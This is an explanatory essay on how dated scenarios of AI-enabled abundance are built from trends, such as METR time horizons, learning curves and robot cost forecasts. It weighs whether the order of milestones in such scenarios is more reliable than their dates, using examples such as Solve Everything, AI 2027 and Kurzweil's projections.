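# Dated scenarios of AI-enabled abundance: how timelines are built from trends, and whether their order is more reliable than their dates

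## What a dated abundance timeline claims

*Solve Everything* (2026), a book-length essay by Alex Wissner-Gross and Peter Diamandis, claims that artificial intelligence (AI) can bring about abundance by 2035. Wissner-Gross is a physicist and investor, and Diamandis is the founder of the XPRIZE competitions. Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026) counts both in a loose "abundance movement" of technologists, founders and investors. Their essay belongs to a small genre, the scenario timeline, which is a story of the future with dated events. A milestone in such a story is an event that the writer defines precisely enough for an observer to tell whether it has happened, and its arrival date is when the writer expects it to happen.

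Anyone judging the 2035 claim at the end of that year would need to know which goods count and how cheap they must be. They would also need to know whether the claim was a prediction or a plan, because a failed prediction is different from a plan that nobody followed.

### Abundance as a measurable state

The word "abundance" is imprecise on its own. *Abundance of what?*, an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, treats limiting the word's scope as an early challenge for the policy movement of the same name. It quotes the writer Matthew Yglesias, who points out that policies to make alcohol more abundant would be easy to devise but bad. For judging a timeline, abundance means that a stated basket of goods and services costs a household only a small share of its income. Someone still has to specify the basket and choose a threshold, the level of the measured quantity that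 marks the milestone.

One measure of abundance is how long people must work to buy a good. *The Simon Abundance Index 2026* (Human Progress, 2026) divides a good's price by the hourly wage to get its "time price". Price and wage are in the same year's money, so the ratio needs no correction for inflation. Between 1980 and 2025 the time prices of 50 basic commodities fell by 70.9 percent on average, so an hour's pay in 2025 bought 3.44 times as much. The index's headline gain is much larger, at 536 percent, because it multiplies the 3.44 by the growth of world population (a factor of 1.85). That second factor doesn't increase what a household can buy. Human Progress is therefore wrong to conclude that the planet is more than six times better supplied "per capita", since the figure per person is 3.44.

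The choice of basket matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Human Progress' *Introducing the American Abundance Index* uses the US Consumer Price Index basket, which includes rent and medical care. An hour's work buys nearly 14 percent more of that basket than in 2006, or roughly 0.7 percent more each year, compared with 2.78 percent a year for the commodities. The gap is wide, but it is only a rough guide to the basket's effect because the two indices cover different workers and periods.

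The other measure is the basket's share of household spending. American households spent 42.5 percent of their budgets on food in 1901 and 13.1 percent in 2002–03, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food*. The combined share of food, clothing and housing fell from 79.8 to 50.1 percent over the same period (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2006). Housing's own share did not decline. It fluctuated, going from just under 30 percent in 1960–61 to more than 37 percent in 1996–97 in the bureau's longer comparison.

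In 2024, the latest full year available, food accounted for 12.9 percent of spending in the United States and housing for 33.4 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). For illustration, the threshold for abundance could be a basket that takes a tenth of spending. "Abundance by 2035" would then be a modest claim if the basket held only food, which is already close to the threshold, but an extraordinary one if it also held housing, because the combined share would have to fall from 46.3 percent to 10 percent in eleven years.

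For a household that lives on wages and spends all it earns, a basket's price in hours of work and its share of income are equivalent measures. A basket that costs ten hours' pay takes a quarter of the income from a forty-hour week. The measures differ when the household has other income, such as dividends or public payments. If P is the basket's price, w the hourly wage, h the hours worked and n the other income, the time price is P/w and the basket's share of income is P/(wh + n). If machines push w towards zero, the time price grows without limit, even for a household whose n would buy the basket many times over. Time prices therefore suit the years in which most people still live by their work, but the share of income is the safer measure for an end state in which machines do most of the work.

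### Cheap production and high output

Household abundance depends on income as well as production costs. A 2022 Taipei Times commentary by a member of the forecasting group RethinkX predicted a "superabundance" of power, mobility, food, education and infrastructure at a tenth of the cost of existing systems. This threshold is clear, but it compares one production system with another and leaves out income. If a household's income also fell by nine tenths, it could buy no more than before.

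The price of AI raises the same difficulty. Simon Willison quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. But households buy little AI directly. How much they gain depends on how much of the price of what they buy came from expert work, and on how much of the saving sellers pass on.

Nor does a high gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, guarantee that households can afford the basket. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains why with two short formulas. For the industrial economy he writes

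Y = A F(K, L),

where output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L. Labour is the scarce factor here, and wages have risen along with output, which has grown about twentyfold in advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution. Korinek then takes as given the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains, and of robots that can do any physical work. The formula becomes

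Y = A F(K, L + M),

where M stands for machines. Because M is simply added to L, a machine can replace a worker one for one, and machines can multiply without bound. Output grows faster than before, while labour loses the scarcity that held up its price. Whether a given family can buy the basket then depends on who owns the machines and on what governments redistribute; Korinek puts income distribution first among his eight policy challenges. Altman has conceded part of the point. At an infrastructure summit in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he acknowledged that the traditional balance between labour and capital is shifting drastically.

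### The four links

Most abundance timelines predict that cognitive work will become cheap first, then physical labour, then energy, and finally goods and services in general. Altman (2025) includes all four steps in his short essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He dates AI agents that do "real cognitive work" to 2025 and thinks robots that can do tasks in the real world may follow in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, after which people could "theoretically have anything else".

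Each link in the chain is supposed to make the others cheaper. In Altman's version, people build the first million humanoid robots in the old way. Those robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. As machines take over the building of data centres, the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of the electricity that runs them. Thought, labour and energy go into nearly everything a household buys, so as they get cheaper, other goods should too. Altman argues this last step least. He gives it a single sentence, which includes the word "theoretically" and the condition "good governance" in brackets, and he doesn't say what happens to the price of goods such as land, which robots cannot multiply.

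Freethink's *The missing tech case for how we create an era of abundance* builds the chain from the same links. AI raises the productivity of knowledge workers, and robotics will do the same for manual workers once it develops "a bit more". Solar panels and batteries turn energy from a commodity that people burn into a technology whose cost keeps falling. But Freethink expects the resulting boom to create new jobs, while Korinek expects human labour to lose its special role. Two timelines can therefore share every link but differ on household incomes, on which abundance depends.

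Each link also needs its own milestone, and "cheap cognitive work" could mean several. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a system can do a job, when firms deploy it, and when society is transformed. In a survey the report cites, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116.

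### Dates, intervals and order

A timeline contains claims of different strengths, often in the same paragraph. A date claim puts a milestone in a given year, as Altman does when he writes that robots "may" arrive in 2027, though that "may" makes the claim hard to prove wrong. An interval claim fixes the time between two milestones but may not date either one. Altman also makes one of these when he imagines a major breakthrough in materials science one year and true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces the next. An order claim is weaker still, because it only places one milestone after another. Korinek makes one when he assumes that fully capable robots will come "soon after" AGI, but he gives no number.

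Some well-known phrases describe the pace of progress. "A century in a decade", a chapter title in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), works like an interval claim because it gives the length of a period of progress but not the year it begins.

A timeline that dates two events also implies the interval between them and their order. The interval can be right when both dates are wrong, and the order can be right even when the interval is wrong too. For example, a timeline might put capable household robots in 2030 and very cheap electricity in 2034. If the robots come in 2036 and the electricity in 2040, both dates are wrong by six years, but the four-year interval and the order are right. If the electricity comes in 2048 instead, only the order is right. If the robots come in 2036 but the electricity comes in 2033, the order is wrong even though the electricity date is off by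 only one year.

### Forecast, conditional scenario and plan

Writers also publish dated stories for different purposes. A forecast describes what the writer thinks will happen, and it is wrong if the event does not occur as described. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its scenario as a forecast. It states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is not a recommendation.

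A conditional scenario describes what would happen if certain conditions held. The Brussels think tank CFG built a set of these from nine yes-or-no conditions, each with a working definition. For instance, "Automated AI R&D" is a yes if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Of the 512 possible combinations, CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future, which it describes as "not predictive". Such a scenario can be tested only if its conditions come true, and it fails if the consequences then do not follow.

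A plan sets out what should happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* resembles the group's *AI 2027* in format, but the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The group writes that it would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention. The plan therefore includes a conditional forecast, and its date is ten years earlier than the one a reader would get by taking 2040 as the group's prediction.

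The 2035 claim has features of all these kinds. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis call their opening scenes "extrapolations", which suggests a forecast, and the whole work a "construction schedule", which suggests a plan. They also sketch three paths, and only one reaches abundance by 2035. On the others, institutions squander AI or an accident halts progress. The judge at the end of 2035 would therefore have to determine which path the world had taken before calling the claim wrong.

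### The most likely year and the middle year

Even a forecast with a single year in its title can mislead, because uncertainty about an arrival date is usually lopsided. A future milestone cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late or never. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, lists several reasons AI could arrive late: progress could stall, a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow it more than expected, or the author could be "fundamentally wrong about everything", which leaves some probability on dates past 2045.

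Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 spreads her belief about some milestone as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 14% | 19% |
| 2028 | 12% | 31% |
| 2029 | 10% | 41% |
| 2030 | 8% | 49% |
| 2031 | 6% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45%, with no single year above 5% | |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the first year by the end of which the milestone has at least a 50 percent chance of having arrived, is 2031. If she has to write one story in which the milestone occurs, she can reasonably place it in 2027, since no other year is more likely. But she also gives an 81 percent chance that the milestone comes after 2027 or never.

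*AI 2027* is an example. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". If 2027 ended uneventfully, that would count against the scenario, but much less against the beliefs behind it.

Forecasters disagree about how much they should try to predict. Some think the underlying trends are regular enough to justify naming calendar years. Others would give only ranges and revise them as evidence comes in. A third group trusts the order of the milestones more than their dates, arguing that a mistake about the overall pace shifts every date in the same direction and can leave the order intact. Critics of all three positions argue that both the dates and the order are unreliable because of bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps that stay slow or scarce however cheap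 everything else becomes.

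## How a timeline is built from trends

A writer who wants to defend the dates in a scenario timeline usually derives them from trends. She chooses a quantity that someone already measures, fits a trend to its past values, and picks the threshold that will mark the milestone. She then calculates when the trend will reach that threshold and adds a lag for deployment. Finally, she links the milestones, so that the time to one can be counted from the arrival of another.

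*AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, defends extrapolation as the baseline for such forecasts. Epoch looks at how a quantity has grown recently, investigates the causes, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. Investigating the causes matters because a forecaster who knows what drives a trend also knows what could end it. For example, Epoch expects the computing power used in AI training to stay on trend to 2030 as long as investment keeps growing, so a forecaster should watch for a fall in investment.

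The method also requires that AI systems have already improved at a task, since otherwise there is no trend to fit. This is one reason Epoch declines to predict a date for AGI from its trends, although it is willing to project scores on benchmarks where AI systems have begun to improve.

### From a growth rate to a date

Suppose a quantity has the value X0 today and grows exponentially at a constant rate g. After t years its value is X0 e^(gt). Setting this equal to the threshold X* and solving for t gives the time to arrival, T:

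T = ln(X*/X0) / g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Forecasters often quote a doubling time d instead of g. The formula then becomes T = d × log2(X*/X0): count the doublings between today's value and the threshold, and multiply by the time each one takes.

Epoch's figures for computing power make a simple test case. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, g is ln 4.5, or about 1.5. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so a thousandfold increase takes 6.9/1.5, or 4.6 years. Epoch projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about a thousand times the computing power of the leading models at the time of its report.

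Because the formula takes a logarithm, even very high thresholds can seem close. Raising the threshold tenfold adds only 3.3 doublings, whatever the starting value, or thirteen months if the doubling time is four months. This holds as long as g stays constant, which means that every doubling takes the same time. Epoch justifies this assumption on the grounds that exponential growth arises whenever a quantity grows in proportion to its current size, as investments often do. If AI speeds up AI research, g will rise and the milestone will come earlier than the formula predicts. A shortage of chips or electricity would lower g and delay the milestone.

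### What METR's time horizon measures

For the first link in the chain, cheap cognitive work, forecasters often use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice.

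METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at any task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80 percent. An employer might care more about a 99 percent horizon, but METR does not report one because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

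A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time across tasks that take people about two hours. It is often misread as the time the AI spends working, but agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It is also misread as an even chance at every two-hour task, but success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to an employee who already knows the project.

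The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Horizons can be far shorter in other fields. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A forecaster who extrapolates the software trend therefore gets a date for software tasks, and needs a further argument to apply that date to cognitive work in general.

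Long horizons are hard to measure even within software. METR marks horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it was using in May 2026. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50 percent, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails as well as enough that it completes. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length is near or beyond the longest task in the suite, and a few results can move the estimate by many hours. The error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and METR reported that they were already wider for models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

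The human times are uncertain too. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), estimated how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would affect a forecast date fairly little, because the arrival formula takes the logarithm of the level, so a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by only 1.2 doubling times. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time itself.

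Some doublings of AI's time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the easier range could predict later doublings too early.

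METR chose an exponential because it fit the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which would level off, because it saw no slowdown in the data. But the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The fit is therefore good evidence about the growth so far but weak evidence that growth won't level off.

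In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

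### Learning curves and the calendar

Forecasts of cheap robots and cheap energy usually start from a learning curve, also known as Wright's law after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright. Unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. As a formula,

C = C0 (Q/Q0)^(-b),

where Q0 is the number of units that makers have produced so far, C0 is the cost at that point, and C is the cost once the total reaches Q. The exponent b determines how steep the curve is. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), so

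learning rate = 1 - 2^(-b).

With a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32 and each doubling reduces the cost to 80 percent of its previous level. Halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings, since 0.8 to the power 3.1 is about 0.5, and reducing it to a fifth takes 7.2 doublings.

There is no time in this formula. A forecaster who knows the learning rate exactly still can't say whether 7.2 doublings will take seven years or seventy. To get a date she has to assume how fast production will grow. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate m, then Q = Q0 e^(mt), and substituting this into Wright's law gives

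C = C0 e^(-bmt).

The cost now falls by the same percentage every year, and the time to reach a target cost C* is ln(C0/C*)/(bm). This is the arrival-date formula again, with bm as the rate of decline. At a learning rate of 20 percent, cost falls 20 percent a year if cumulative production doubles every year, but only 7.2 percent a year if it doubles every three years.

Forecasters call a steady yearly fall in cost Moore's law. The name originally referred to the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years, but many writers now apply it to any technology that improves at a constant yearly rate. As long as production grows steadily, Wright's law and Moore's law fit the same cost data equally well, so we can't tell from the data whether costs fall because of experience or the passing of time. Their forecasts differ once the pace of production changes. If cumulative production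 starts doubling twice as fast, Wright's law implies that costs will fall twice as fast, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the same rate. An abundance timeline in which AI causes a manufacturing boom therefore depends on Wright's law being the better description.

### A published calculation for robots

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how far the cost of humanoid robots would fall as production grows. It starts from production of "perhaps around 10,000 units" a year and 100,000 robots built so far, then supposes that output grows 100,000-fold, to a billion robots a year. That is about 16.6 doublings. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the cost would fall to 0.8^16.6, or about 2.5 percent, of its starting level, so a robot that costs $50,000 at the start would end up costing a little over $1,200.

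All the inputs are assumptions. The present output is a rough guess, and the paper explicitly assumes the total built so far. The learning rate was measured, but for solar panels. Even for solar panels, it may not be quite right. The paper also reports that their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. At face value, those figures imply a learning rate of about 27 percent. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't establish the true rate, but they show how uncertain it is.

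The number of doublings has a subtler problem. Wright's law depends on the total number of robots ever built, but the billion is a single year's output. The calculation assumes that both grow by the same factor. That would be right if yearly output kept growing at the rate implied by its starting figures, but a cumulative total worth ten years of current output fits growth of only about 10 percent a year, and 16.6 doublings at that rate would take more than a century. If yearly output instead doubled every year until it reached a billion, the world would have built about two billion robots in total. That is 14.3 doublings from 100,000, and the cost would fall by about 96 percent. The final price would be about two-thirds higher than with 16.6 doublings.

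The paper attaches no date to the calculation. If cumulative output doubled every year, 16.6 doublings would take about 17 years, and if it doubled every three years, they would take about 50. The learning curve doesn't show how quickly output will double, so the case for a fast pace has to rest on other evidence. The paper notes that a billion robots a year is roughly ten times the number of cars made annually, but that a car is also roughly ten times bigger and heavier than a humanoid robot. It adds that robots could learn partly in simulation, which would bring costs down faster than production alone.

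### Adding lags and linking milestones

A trend date for an AI capability is the date on which a system first passes a test. The effect on prices comes later, as implied by the RAND report's distinction between doing a job and deploying the system. For example, according to Epoch, the drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 under current procedures are already in development, so even a large improvement in AI drug design is unlikely to put new medicines on the market by then. For a milestone like this, the forecaster adds a lag L to the trend time T, giving a total wait of T + L. In medicine, L could be longer than T.

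For office work, the lag may begin with a gap between test tasks and real ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from an estimated 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to estimate an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He found that horizons projected from METR's trend were 33 times as long.

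If real-world horizons doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings of four months each, or a lag of twenty months. But Naam estimates that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If he is right, the gap is widening and no fixed lag can account for it. His estimate depends on his own adjustment and on only a few months of data. OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement, but they also show that forecasters should not treat a benchmark date as the date the work becomes cheap.

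The last step is to link the milestones. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why cheap cognition might lead to cheap robots. AI researchers that exist only as software would soon be limited by their inability to act in the physical world. Robotics would then become the most profitable activity and attract investment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a technical reason. The two main barriers to useful robots are control and cost. Control depends largely on better algorithms and larger AI models, and the learning curve applies to cost.

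In a timeline, such a link means that the second milestone's arrival date is the first one's date plus any lag plus the second one's own T. An error in the first date therefore carries over to the second. Milestones without a link are dated independently.

### A worked example with three milestones

The following example applies these steps to AI, robots and solar power. The doubling time for AI and the target price for robots come from published sources, and the 20 percent learning rate is the figure *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives for solar panels. The other inputs are illustrative, and the example includes no deployment lags.

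| Milestone | Change needed | Doublings | Time per doubling | Clock starts | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI does month-long tasks at 80% reliability | Time horizon from 3.1 to 167 hours | 5.75, of the time horizon | 4 months | May 2026 | April 2028 |
| B. Cheap general-purpose robots | Price from $50,000 to $10,000 | 7.2, of cumulative output | 1 year | April 2028 (arrival of A) | Mid-2035 |
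| C. Cheap solar power with storage | Cost falls by half | 3.1, of cumulative output | 3 years | January 2027 | Spring 2036 |

A month of work here is 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. The 80 percent time horizon has to grow about 54-fold, or double 5.75 times, to reach that from 3.1 hours. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's earlier plot as four months, so that growth would take 23 months. The starting value is illustrative but realistic, since Naam puts METR's 80 percent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 4 hours. Starting from 4 hours would bring the arrival date forward by about six weeks.

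The threshold of 167 hours is more than ten times the longest horizon that METR considered reliable in May 2026, so the trend has to continue far beyond the range anyone had checked. Testing whether AI has reached the milestone would also require month-long tasks and people to time on them.

The $10,000 threshold for robots comes from an economic model that 80,000 Hours attributes to Epoch AI. In that model, once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000, economic output starts to grow by 30 percent a year, doubling about every 2.6 years. As in Korinek's second formula, the robots substitute for human workers, so reaching the price in the table matters only if the robots are capable enough to do that work.

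The price has to fall to a fifth of its starting value, which takes 7.2 doublings at a 20 percent learning rate. If makers had built 100,000 robots by April 2028, they would have built about 15 million by mid-2035, half of them in the final year. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year, so building seven million robots in a year looks physically possible. The starting point is less realistic, because the example freezes the price at $50,000 until the AI milestone arrives, although makers would be gaining experience before then. It also assumes that output begins to double every year as soon as the AI is ready, but firms would need time to design the robots and convert factories.

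Solar power needs fewer doublings, but each takes longer. Halving the cost requires cumulative output to grow about 8.6-fold, or 3.1 doublings, which takes a little over nine years at three years per doubling. The example applies the learning rate for panels alone to the combined cost of panels and storage. A more careful forecast would use a separate learning curve for batteries and would also treat land, installation and grid connections separately, since these don't necessarily get cheaper as panel output grows.

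In the base case, solar power reaches its target price only about ten months after robots reach theirs, so a modest change in the inputs could reverse the order. The solar date is calculated independently of the robot date, even though abundance writers expect cheap robots to help build cheap energy. With so short a gap, that help would come too late to make much difference.

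## The case for naming calendar dates

The three dates in the worked example came from inputs that anyone could dispute. Some writers accept this and name years anyway, because they think a date with visible assumptions is more useful than no date. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis go further than most by giving a schedule of which fields they expect AI to master and when, ending with their 2035 deadline.

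### A schedule in three phases

The essay *Solve Everything* came out on 15 February 2026, according to Daily Friend. Its first phase runs from 2026 to 2027 and covers fields made of pure information: mathematics, code and physics. Chemistry, materials science and biology follow in 2028–2031. By then, robotic laboratories are supposed to search for new compounds around the clock, and a "virtual cell", a computer model of a living cell, is supposed to let researchers debug biology like software. Energy, climate, food and infrastructure come last, in 2032–2035.

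The phases are in this order because solving each field is meant to make the next one solvable. RDCO, a data company whose notes summarise the essay chapter by chapter, describes a "domino effect" in which solving mathematics leads to solving physics, then materials science, then fusion.

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis call a field "solved" once computing power, rather than expert talent, limits its progress, so that anyone who wants more answers can buy more computation. They place every field on a six-level scale that ends in this state.

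| Level | State of the field | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| L0, ill-posed | No agreed measure of success; people decide by anecdote and politics | Corporate strategy |
| L1, measurable | A scoreboard exists, but no reliable way to raise the score | Tracking sales conversion rates |
| L2, repeatable | Practitioners follow checklists and standard procedures | Pre-flight checks |
| L3, automated | AI handles about 80 percent of routine work | A chatbot that passes hard cases to a person |
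| L4, industrialised | Customers pay for verified results instead of hours of work | Robotic assembly in a factory |
| L5, commoditised | Output grows with computing power, and suppliers compete on price | Gene sequencing for $100 |

L5 is the only level that requires price competition, so it comes closest to household abundance. But it describes how a field supplies its product, and doesn't specify what share of anyone's income the product takes.

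The essay's definition also allows a field to be solved while its famous problems remain open. In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who denied that AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad meant mathematics was solved. Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Under the definition, mathematics could be solved with the Riemann hypothesis still unproven, provided that progress depended on computing power rather than on mathematicians. That makes the milestone easier to reach but harder to check. The opening scene of *Solve Everything*, set in 2026, has a more testable version. In it, formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, has become a commodity "priced in cents per theorem".

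The schedule applies only to the "Bright Path", one of the essay's three branches, in which governments pay for results and fund 15 "moonshots" ranging from organs on demand to commercial fusion. On the "Muddle Path", companies and bureaucracies use AI to widen their margins, and the public gets efficiency without abundance. On the "Dark Path", a safety incident leads to a freeze while shadow markets grow. According to RDCO, the essay places the choice among the three paths in a window of about 18 months, during which decisions about standards, data and infrastructure will become hard to reverse. If the window opened at publication, it closes around August 2027. Without a probability for the Bright Path, the schedule can't be used to estimate the probability of abundance by 2035.

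### Which dates have a trend behind them

The early dates have the most evidence. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When the essay appeared, the best scores on Tier 4, its hardest part, had risen from 13 to 19 percent. Epoch AI had separately projected from benchmark trends that AI could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. It expected AI to solve benchmarks of well-defined software problems in 2026 and hours-long research engineering problems in 2027. It was unsure when AI would prove substantive mathematical results on its own, but thought this plausible before 2030.

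The 2027 date for mathematics rests on a measured trend in test results. Whether systems that pass those tests will make mathematics a cheap utility is a separate question. Epoch thinks a system that solves such benchmarks might sketch arguments, find relevant results and formalise proofs, much as coding assistants help programmers. It also warns that the hardest mathematics benchmarks are further from mathematicians' daily work than software benchmarks are from programmers'. There is no comparable measure of progress for the claim that simulation will replace experiment in physics by 2027.

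For the second phase, Wissner-Gross and Diamandis argue mainly by analogy with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. In RDCO's summary of the argument, AI succeeded at structure prediction because the field had a clear purpose, defined tasks, plentiful data and a rigorous contest called CASP, in which teams predict structures that the organisers have not yet released. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis claim that the same approach will work for battery chemistry, superconductors and fusion containment. But laboratories had spent decades depositing protein structures in a public database before AlphaFold could learn from them. The analogy suggests what a field needs before AI can transform it, but not how quickly a field without such data will acquire it. Epoch finds usable trends for some desk work in biology, such as answering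 open-ended questions, which it expects AI to do well by 2030, though with large uncertainty. It expects physical research to have advanced proportionally less by then than anything digital.

Solar power is the best-supported part of the third phase, since it has a learning curve and the essay sets a target of less than $0.02 per kilowatt-hour, according to RDCO. Commercial fusion has no comparable record, because no fusion plant has yet sold electricity. The dates for climate, food and infrastructure depend on earlier steps happening on time. The essay cites four curves that it says have reached critical speed together: the quality of AI models, the cost of machine thought, the ease of connecting AI to other systems, and the availability of computing power for hire. These curves describe AI and its use, not how fast anyone can build a power station or change a food system, so the 2032–2035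 dates are largely assertions.

### What an hour of robot labour will cost

RethinkX's forecast for humanoid robots is narrower and easier to check. In *Near-zero cost labor*, Seba, Dorr and Libby divide a robot's lifetime cost by its hours of useful work. They assume a lifetime cost of $40,000 to $200,000 and about 7,000 productive hours a year for three years. That gives roughly 20,000 hours, so an hour costs between $2 and $10. They start the curve in 2025 and estimate that the cost will fall at least tenfold every eight years, or 25 percent a year. RethinkX's *15 Insights into Humanoid Robotics* converts the curve into dated prices of under $10 an hour at market entry, under $1 before 2035 and under $0.10 before 2045.

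The assumptions support these dates with a margin of a few years. The table also includes a less favourable case, in which the $200,000 robot works only 2,000 useful hours a year, about as many as a full-time human worker.

| Cost per hour in 2025 | Reaches $1 | Reaches $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2027 | 2035 |
| $10 | 2033 | 2041 |
| $33 (2,000 hours a year) | 2037 | 2045 |

In the less favourable case the forecast misses both deadlines, the second only narrowly. Both the starting cost and the slope are estimates, not measurements. Seba and colleagues calculated the starting cost from assumed costs and hours before anyone had deployed such robots in significant numbers, and they call the slope a "rough estimate".

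Later evidence is mixed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI hardware, found that the Chinese maker Unitree had cut its price from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months. That is a drop of more than 45 percent, compared with at most about 35 percent under a 25 percent annual decline. But SemiAnalysis adds that buyers don't regard these robots as useful beyond entertainment and research, and a robot that does no useful work has no meaningful cost per hour of labour. Another page by RethinkX puts current rental rates at roughly $10 to $30 an hour, above the range it had forecast for 2025. Rental rates include the supplier's margin, so they don't directly refute a forecast of cost. The investment bank William Blair expects operating costs to drop below $10 an hour only in the early 2030s and at scale. If the cost reached $10 an hour in 2031 and then fell at RethinkX's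 rate, it would reach $1 in 2039.

RethinkX also cites a historical rule. It claims that disruption has always followed when a technology cut costs at least tenfold relative to the existing system, and concludes that the displacement of much human labour is "inevitable". The rule can apply only once a robot does the same job as the worker. A robot that costs a tenth of a worker's hourly wage saves nothing if it takes ten hours to do what the worker does in one.

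### Kurzweil's method and Epoch's shorter range

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on a logarithmic scale across the twentieth century and through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He estimated that a computer would need about 10^16 calculations per second to match the functions of a human brain, and projected that $1,000 would buy this much around 2020. He allowed more time for software and expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. He then extended the curve further and dated the "Singularity" to 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would far exceed all human intelligence.

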